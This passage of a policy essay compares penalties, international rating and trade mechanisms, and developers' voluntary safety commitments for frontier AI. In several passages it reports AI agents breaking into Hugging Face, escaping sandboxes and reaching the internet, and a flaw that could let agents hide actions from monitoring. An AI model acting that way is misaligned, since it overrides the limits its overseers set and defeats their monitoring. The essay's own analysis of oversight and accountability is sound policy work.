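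The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Deliberately skipping the test clearly qualifies, and failing to notice that the June version needed its own test might count as negligence. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* makes refusing the Commission access to a model a separate ground for a fine under the same cap, so the developer can't limit its exposure to fines by hiding the model.

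California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same limits as New York.

| Maximum penalty | Annual turnover of 100 million | Annual turnover of 50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €15 million | €1.5 billion |
| California | None, because the developer isn't "large" | $1 million per violation |
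| New York and Illinois | None, for the same reason | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine equals almost 11 days of the company's revenue. If a court treated the skipped test and the misleading report as separate violations, the total could reach $2 million in California and perhaps $4 million in New York, which would still be trivial for such a company.

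Legislators had considered higher penalties. The California State Assembly's analysis records that SB 53's maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million. Even the original figures would have been small for the largest developers.

A fine deters a purely profit-seeking company when the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the company gains from the breach. Suppose skipping a required test brings a release forward by a month and earns the developer an extra €100 million. A 7% chance of paying a €1.5 billion fine would be enough to make the breach unprofitable. If the fine were only $1 million, the developer would still profit even if it were certain to be caught.

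This comparison leaves out other consequences of a proven breach, which could embarrass the company, alarm its customers and lead to other lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of public contracts and to require frontier developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. Losing a defence contract or an insurance policy could hurt a developer much more than a state fine. But these pressures depend on how buyers and insurers react, so they are a weak substitute for a penalty large enough to deter breaches.

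Very large fines can also make companies secretive. A manager who discovers the skipped test in July might keep quiet if admitting it could cost €1.5 billion. Regulators could set much smaller fines for developers that promptly report their own breaches and restrict the model until they have run the test. They could keep the highest fines for developers that conceal breaches.

The state laws are also weak in this case because they penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If the framework requires a test "before release" without saying which version, the developer can argue that the March test was enough. It could also amend the framework to drop the repeat test, and would have 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. An international standard would need to require developers to test the released version, or to repeat the test after a set amount of further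 training.

### Ratings, lists and trade rules for governments

If the developer's home government receives the engineer's report and does nothing, another country may still be able to fine the company. But other governments would also want a way to press the home government to act. Aviation, finance and trade each have a method that might be useful.

Since 1992, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has rated other countries' aviation authorities, rather than individual airlines, on whether they can enforce ICAO's safety standards. Airlines from a country in Category 1 can apply to expand their flights to the US. If the FAA moves the country to Category 2, its airlines can generally keep their existing US routes but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't use their own flight codes to sell seats on those airlines' flights.

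The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines couldn't open new US routes while travel recovered from the pandemic, and the FAA restored the higher rating in September 2023 only after the government improved its aviation authority. The airlines had a strong reason to push for reform even though the FAA's complaint was about their regulator.

A similar rating could work for AI in a large market such as the EU. If a foreign regulator ignored the skipped test, the EU could leave that country's existing models on sale but refuse new ones until the regulator improved. Customers wouldn't suddenly lose a service, so the threat would be more believable than the threat of a complete ban.

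Some of the FAA's advantages wouldn't carry over to a frontier AI regulator. The FAA applies agreed international standards, which don't yet exist for frontier AI. Aircraft also have to land at an airport, whereas people can reach a foreign model over the internet or download its weights. The FAA can rely on the size of the American market, but governments that gave the US a low rating for AI would lose the newest American models, as they would under certification.

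The FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, publishes two lists of countries and updates them three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them under closer monitoring. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, such as Iran and North Korea, and the FATF asks other countries to apply extra checks or stronger measures against them.

The FATF can't fine a country, but listing one puts pressure on it because foreign banks then look more carefully at its payments, which makes business slower and more expensive. Turkey spent almost three years on the grey list and left it in June 2024 after reforms. An AI body could publish similar lists without a treaty or its own inspectors. It could name countries whose regulators don't enforce testing, and cloud companies, insurers and large customers could then demand extra evidence before using models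 from those countries.

Those businesses might not respond as banks do, however. Banks can't safely ignore a listing, because they have a legal duty to check for suspicious money and can face heavy penalties if they fail. A company that buys access to an AI model usually has no similar duty to check how the developer tested it, though governments could create one, starting with their own purchases. Politics would also affect who appeared on the list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but put it on neither list, although Ukraine had pressed for the black list.

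The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits the rules that governments can impose on imported products. If a relevant international standard exists, governments have to use it as a basis for their own technical rules, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A national rule that follows the standard for such an aim is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another government can still challenge the rule, but has to overcome that presumption.

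A dispute over sardines shows how this can give a voluntary standard legal weight. The EU allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines, which shut out a species that Peru exported. The international food standard allowed other species to be sold under the name with a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". In 2002, WTO judges ruled against the EU because it hadn't used that standard as a basis for its rule.

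If this approach applied to AI, a country could adopt an international test for cyberattack ability with less fear of a trade complaint, but it would have to justify using a very different test. This could also work against safety. If the international standard required 100 attempts and a government wanted 300, the government might have to show that 100 were too few to protect the public, while a developer's home country argued that the extra attempts were an unnecessary burden.

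Who wrote the standard would matter too. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standardising body has to be open to all WTO members. A testing method from ISO and IEC would probably count as an international standard, but one written by the Network's ten members alone probably wouldn't. If the Network wanted its method to count, it would have to open its membership or take the method to a wider body.

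It isn't clear how far the agreement would cover frontier models. It applies to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, which falls under a separate WTO agreement with looser rules on standards. Requirements for a model that never leaves the company would be even harder to bring under the agreement. Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body hasn't had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often appeal and leave it unresolved. Even if the dispute system worked fully, it wouldn't help with the government that ignored the engineer's report, because the agreement restricts the technical rules a country may impose but doesn't require it to have a testing rule or enforce one.

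## What developers have promised, and what they have kept

Where no law requires a developer to test its models, outsiders can hold it only to its promises. Most of the promises developers have made jointly come from five texts.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Main promises | Built-in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Test models before release, protect their weights, report on them publicly | None |
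| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7 governments, for developers to follow | Manage risks and report on them | Voluntary reports that the OECD publishes |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, with more joining later | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks stay above a threshold | The published framework |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | An auditor that the company hires |
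| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Nine companies and nine governments | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down, share information on incidents | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |

### Washington and Hiroshima, 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. They promised to have both employees and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased weights, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

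Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope changed between the first two rounds of commitments. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so a company slightly behind could have released a new model that none of the commitments covered. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

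The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but the administration changed before that happened. In November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises under President Trump, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments.

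The G7 countries published their Hiroshima code in October 2023. It has 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and technical standards, but companies didn't sign it, unlike the White House text. It includes a promise to report publicly on "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" (Fortune, 2025). Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has invited developers to answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD doesn't verify the answers, and participation is voluntary.

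### The Seoul promise to stop

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The group included Zhipu.ai from China, two companies from the United Arab Emirates and most of the leading American developers. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

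Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and the threshold at which it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards couldn't keep a risk below that threshold, according to the government announcement in FE News, *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*.

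This is the strictest promise in the five texts, but each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government and others "as appropriate". A company could raise its threshold whenever a model came close to it, and so keep the promise without ever stopping.

### The White House accord of 2026

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. It has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

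1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. It ensures that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

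The promise that models won't hack is unusually absolute, and the signatories made it only two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's tests that autumn found more ways for agents to escape, so probably no developer can guarantee yet that its models won't hack.

The accord gives outside auditors a formal role, but it doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards together. Google's auditor could therefore run a demanding test while Meta's auditor could just read a summary of internal results, and both companies would meet this part of the accord.

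Trump called the accord "morally binding". WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking, or had previously promised, some of the steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university, was more positive and said the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

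The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on some. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the January date. These deadlines make it possible to say when a company is late, but a company can meet the one for hiring an auditor before the auditor has checked anything.

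### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration is the only one of the five that several governments signed alongside companies. The Dutch government's page, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists these signatories:

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

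Press counts of the signatories differ; BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, counted six countries and ten companies. It also reported that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, though the declaration remains open to them. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed both the Paris text and the White House accord.

Some of the developers' promises are firmer than others. They commit without qualification to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They commit to supporting independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and later only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders test a model before release could argue that starting now would be inconsistent with its existing practices.

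Developers make a firmer promise about shutdown. They commit to having mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and internal use, as long as they control its operation. This excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that safeguards will be removed from open-weight models and the importance of dealing with it.

The declaration also promises "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. This could matter a lot in a country that has such standards, but it adds little where the government relies on voluntary arrangements, as it does in the US, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. On incident reporting, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information and will explore whether a new mechanism would help.

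New promises of this kind are still appearing. On 4 December 2026, executives from several developers attended a reception at Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, which say that developers and the businesses using their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National reports that the principles aren't designed to shape future regulation.

### How far companies kept the White House commitments

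Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the full team settled the others.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had made its commitments only about five months before the cut-off.

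Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none got full marks. (One line of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores are too low to produce that figure.) Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements giving the US AI institute direct access to their models.

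The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. But half the companies didn't make models that produce either, and most of those got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

The overall scores can hide serious gaps because every question counts equally. Only three questions concern model weights, compared with seven on public reporting, so a company could leave its weights unprotected, do everything else, and still score 90%.

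A zero also doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company might protect its weights well but keep the details secret so that thieves can't use them. The 17% is therefore better evidence that outsiders can check very little than that the weights are easy to steal.

A company can also score well without having changed anything because of its promise. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but doing so also helps advertise the models. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they have done to keep it and what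 they changed because of it.

### What the Seoul frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul promises are harder to score because each company's obligations depend on the framework it wrote for itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had published one, so at least four of the original 16 had missed the deadline, which was the Paris summit early that year.

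Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks.

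| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The largest gap is in governance, and companies could close much of it without new science. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and most didn't describe a senior executive responsible for risk. Appointing such an executive is much easier than inventing a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its developers.

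Most companies scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of anything measurable. This undermines the Seoul promise in particular, because outsiders can't tell whether a company should have stopped if its threshold is simply "unacceptable risk".

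Some companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. If one developer releases a risky model, a second can say that its similar model adds little danger, and a third can then compare its model with both.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a thin framework could score below a careless one with an impressive document. The scores also depend on the criteria. Stelling and colleagues based theirs on an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also a co-author of their paper. They compare a new industry with others that have had decades to develop their methods, and they accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The 54% figure depends less on that comparison, since each practice behind it had already been adopted by at least one company.

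Someone has to examine a company's internal practices to find out whether it follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers three ways to do this. A reviewer could grade each promise as the company wrote it, turn the promises into specific controls and check those, or judge how well developed the company's processes are. Grading the original wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. A specific control, such as a monthly review of who may copy the model's weights, leaves dated records that the reviewer can request.

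### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. It was arguably the most capable model available, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, but Google published nothing about its safety tests on the day of release.

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later, its head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Google published a first model card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April.

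In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI published the letter, which called on Google to set a timeline for its future safety reports. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI and other outside testers. But it confirmed that AISI had not had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

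Google can reasonably argue that a report published a month after release still meets the wording of the commitments. In Seoul, companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and to be open about their risk assessments, but they didn't say when. The White House commitments, which required reports on significant new public releases, set no deadline either.

The "experimental" label is a much weaker defence. The risk that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack depends on what it can do and who can use it, and Google had given the public access. If developers could avoid reporting by choosing a different label, the promise would apply only when they wanted it to.

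Google probably kept to the wording of its reporting promise but didn't serve its purpose, which was to let others judge a model's risks while that could still affect how they used it. If the promise had said "on the day of release", there would have been almost no room to dispute whether Google kept it.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety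 procedures.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer commits to pausing, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

In return, the company offers more information. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) contains a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports, rules for outside review of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says it wants to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders may therefore learn more about how dangerous a model is, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop. Anthropic had also revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

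Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) adds that Anthropic had hoped the industry would agree on the risks, but it had not. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to a statement cited by Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

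This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company could make its own models safer without necessarily making the world safer. If Anthropic stopped training for a year to improve its security while a less careful company continued, that company might be the first to build a model that can attack a power grid. Anthropic might then have no comparable model with which to study the danger or help defenders.

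But every other developer can use the same argument. If each will stop only when its rivals do, none will stop, and the exception applies when competition is fiercest and a pause would be most useful. Anthropic had also promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its threshold, and the government's announcement includes no exception based on what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that it sets its own thresholds and may revise them. That would be consistent with the Seoul text, but the promise would then constrain it very little.

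Anthropic announced the change, explained it and recorded it in a list of versions, which counts in its favour. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. If Anthropic's reasoning for the change is right, though, nobody should rely on any company's promise to pause while its competitors are free to continue.

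### What the promises have achieved

Before 2023, no developer had published a document like the Responsible Scaling Policy. By the end of 2025, a dozen had, so outsiders could at least examine the documents' weaknesses. According to GovAI, these documents also served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Once California required large developers to follow their published frameworks, breaking a previously voluntary promise could lead to a fine.

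Access for government testers has grown too. When Wang and colleagues collected their evidence, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the American institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, which makes a repeat of the Gemini episode somewhat less likely. Developers can still refuse access. The Next Web reports that an early draft of Trump's June executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

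Several developers have also slowed down. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its frontier training and was moving resources into safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

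Anthropic also stopped some work, six months after dropping its promise to pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model reached the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and get online. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before restarting.

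These pauses are the best evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of speed without a legal order. They don't refute Anthropic's argument about competition, because stopping for a few weeks sets a developer back far less than stopping for a year. OpenAI probably gave up more by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. All the training pauses came after something had gone wrong, whereas the Seoul promise was supposed to stop a developer before that point.

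OpenAI also decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to restart training. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and by then OpenAI had been training its most advanced models again for three weeks.

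## How standards and voluntary commitments differ

OpenAI restarted its most advanced training in October 2026 after deciding for itself that it had met conditions it had chosen. An international standard would move at least some of those decisions outside the company. The table compares a commitment that has no legal backing to a possible international standard written into national law and enforced by a regulator.

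| Duty | Form | Who sets the threshold | Who may change it | Who sees the evidence | Who judges compliance | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Commitment | The developer | The developer | Testers it invites, and the public in part | The developer | Criticism |
| Test before release | Standard | Governments together | Governments together | The regulator | The regulator | A fine or a ban on sale |
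| Give outsiders access | Commitment | The developer | The developer | The chosen tester, often in confidence | The developer | A complaint from the tester, if its contract allows one |
| Give outsiders access | Standard | Governments together | Governments together | The regulator and testers it approves | The regulator | A fine |
| Report incidents | Commitment | The developer, which decides what counts | The developer | Whoever the developer tells | Nobody, if the incident stays secret | Embarrassment, if it comes out |
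| Report incidents | Standard | Governments, which define an incident and a deadline | Governments together | The regulator, which can warn others | The regulator | A fine |
| Halt when a risk is too high | Commitment | The developer | The developer, even during a training run | Executives and the board | Executives and the board | Loss of trust |
| Halt when a risk is too high | Standard | Governments together | Governments together | The regulator | The regulator, with an appeal to the courts | An order to stop, and a fine |

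### The same test with a different judge

Suppose a developer promises to have each new model attack a simulated network 300 times with its safeguards off, and to delay the release if any attempt succeeds. A standard could set the same requirement. The only difference would then be accountability. The developer could, a week before a release, weaken its own promise by cutting the number of attempts to 50, or it could decide that a partial success didn't count, whereas a standard would require it to persuade somebody else to accept either decision.

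A voluntary commitment can be at least as demanding as a law, even if nobody can enforce it. The Seoul promise to stop developing a model is strict, while California's law is enforceable but lets each large developer set its own thresholds.

Developers that signed the Paris Declaration committed to having shutdown mechanisms, which goes further than California's AI safety law. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but the final law left both out. California could still fine these developers for breaking its rules, whereas the Paris commitments are not enforceable by fines.

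Laws on incident reporting can be more specific than voluntary commitments. The Paris signatories committed to sharing information and reporting incidents, but they set no deadline and didn't define which incidents count. Illinois law defines them and usually requires a report within 72 hours. The limit falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). In California, according to DLA Piper (2025), the state must also let members of the public report incidents, and from 2027 it will publish anonymised yearly summaries. A company that found an unfamiliar agent in its network could therefore alert the state even if the agent's developer didn't.

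Even a binding duty can depend on evidence the developer prepares. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, mostly have developers assess and disclose their own risks. A regulator that sees only the developer's documents can judge whether they are complete, but may have little idea whether they are true.

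Governments can also keep evidence from the public. On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which US officials get early access to frontier models. Testers need to keep some results secret, but there seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret, since outsiders need it to tell whether officials treat developers alike.

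### The EU Code as a form in between

A developer can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but the duties in the AI Act apply either way. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code sets out one detailed way to address them. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, so a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code.

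This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, under which a regulator must start by assuming that a company has met the law. The text of the Act in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* reserves that presumption for companies that follow a harmonised standard, meaning one the European standards bodies have written at the Commission's request. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* nevertheless describes the Code as offering a "presumption of compliance".

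Suppose a harmonised standard required 300 attempts at a cyberattack test, and a developer made all 300. If the Commission thought that was too few, it would have to show that the developer had broken the law. If the figure came from a code instead, the developer could offer the attempts as evidence, but the Commission wouldn't have to presume that they were enough. In practice the difference may be small, because the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company that had followed a code the Commission had endorsed.

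The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the EU AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, aren't on the list either.

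The Code affects even companies that haven't signed it, because they must report what they do instead and explain why that satisfies the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. For example, a developer that tested its model only at the end of training would have to explain how it controlled the risks that the Code's earlier tests are meant to catch. It could also expect officials to request more information and more access to its models, because they would know less about its methods.

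Signatories get some leniency in return. The Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it said it wouldn't necessarily treat a new signatory's unfinished measures as a breach. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then have to prove its compliance as Meta must. A developer that withdrew from the Paris Declaration would have no such duty unless a national law imposed one.

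The Commission can still question companies that have signed. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about their recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

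Uuk also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who complain that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to test a model itself, so it would mainly need more staff and equipment. Until it has enough of both, a developer that misreports a test might be only slightly more likely to be caught than one that breaks a voluntary commitment.

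### How a promise becomes enforceable

California has turned developers' own promises into legal duties. Its statute, published in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to repeat its cyberattack test after any further training. The law doesn't require that promise, but once the developer has made it, skipping the repeat test breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can sue.

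*California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) points out that a company commits a further violation if it makes misleading statements about following its framework.

The same statute can bring international standards into American law, because it requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains a similar clause, which requires the description to be "in detail". If ISO published a good test for cyberattack ability and a developer's framework adopted it, departing from the test would become a breach without any new legislation. However, a developer could probably satisfy the clause by explaining that it had considered the ISO test and preferred its own.

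New York may be able to narrow that choice, because its RAISE Act lets a new state office make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosures, according to the New York State Senate, so outsiders can see which developers have accepted that the law covers them.

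Making promises enforceable can also make them vaguer. A developer that promises 300 attempts and makes only 250 is easier to sue than one that promises "appropriate testing", so lawyers have good reason to recommend the second wording. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have the same problem, because it would legally require companies to develop and follow their own frameworks. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a US federal bill, would partly address this by having licensed outside organisations assess whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. A vague framework could then fail even if the company had followed it fully.

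Consumer-protection law is another way to hold developers to their public claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a developer advertised that it tested every model for cyberattack ability but had skipped one, the FTC would have a fairly good case if customers cared about the test. A hospital choosing software might well care, though someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably wouldn't.

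A promise to pause in future is harder to enforce this way. The developer could say that it meant the promise when it made it and announced the change openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under this law. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated it. A penalty seven years later would do little about a dangerous model, and this kind of enforcement wouldn't apply to a developer that never promised anything.

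Government contracts can work faster. An agency that buys access to a model can require the developer to run an agreed test on every new version and hand over the results. If the developer skips the test, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract. In the US, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can also owe three times the government's loss. But the agency can choose to overlook a breach if it needs the model, and the contract may not cover versions that the developer sells to other customers.

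### The case for voluntary commitments

Developers can act on a promise long before a law takes effect. OpenAI proposed new containment practices 11 weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Illinois passed its law in the same month as the attack, but the audits it requires won't begin until 2028. The European Commission says the AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

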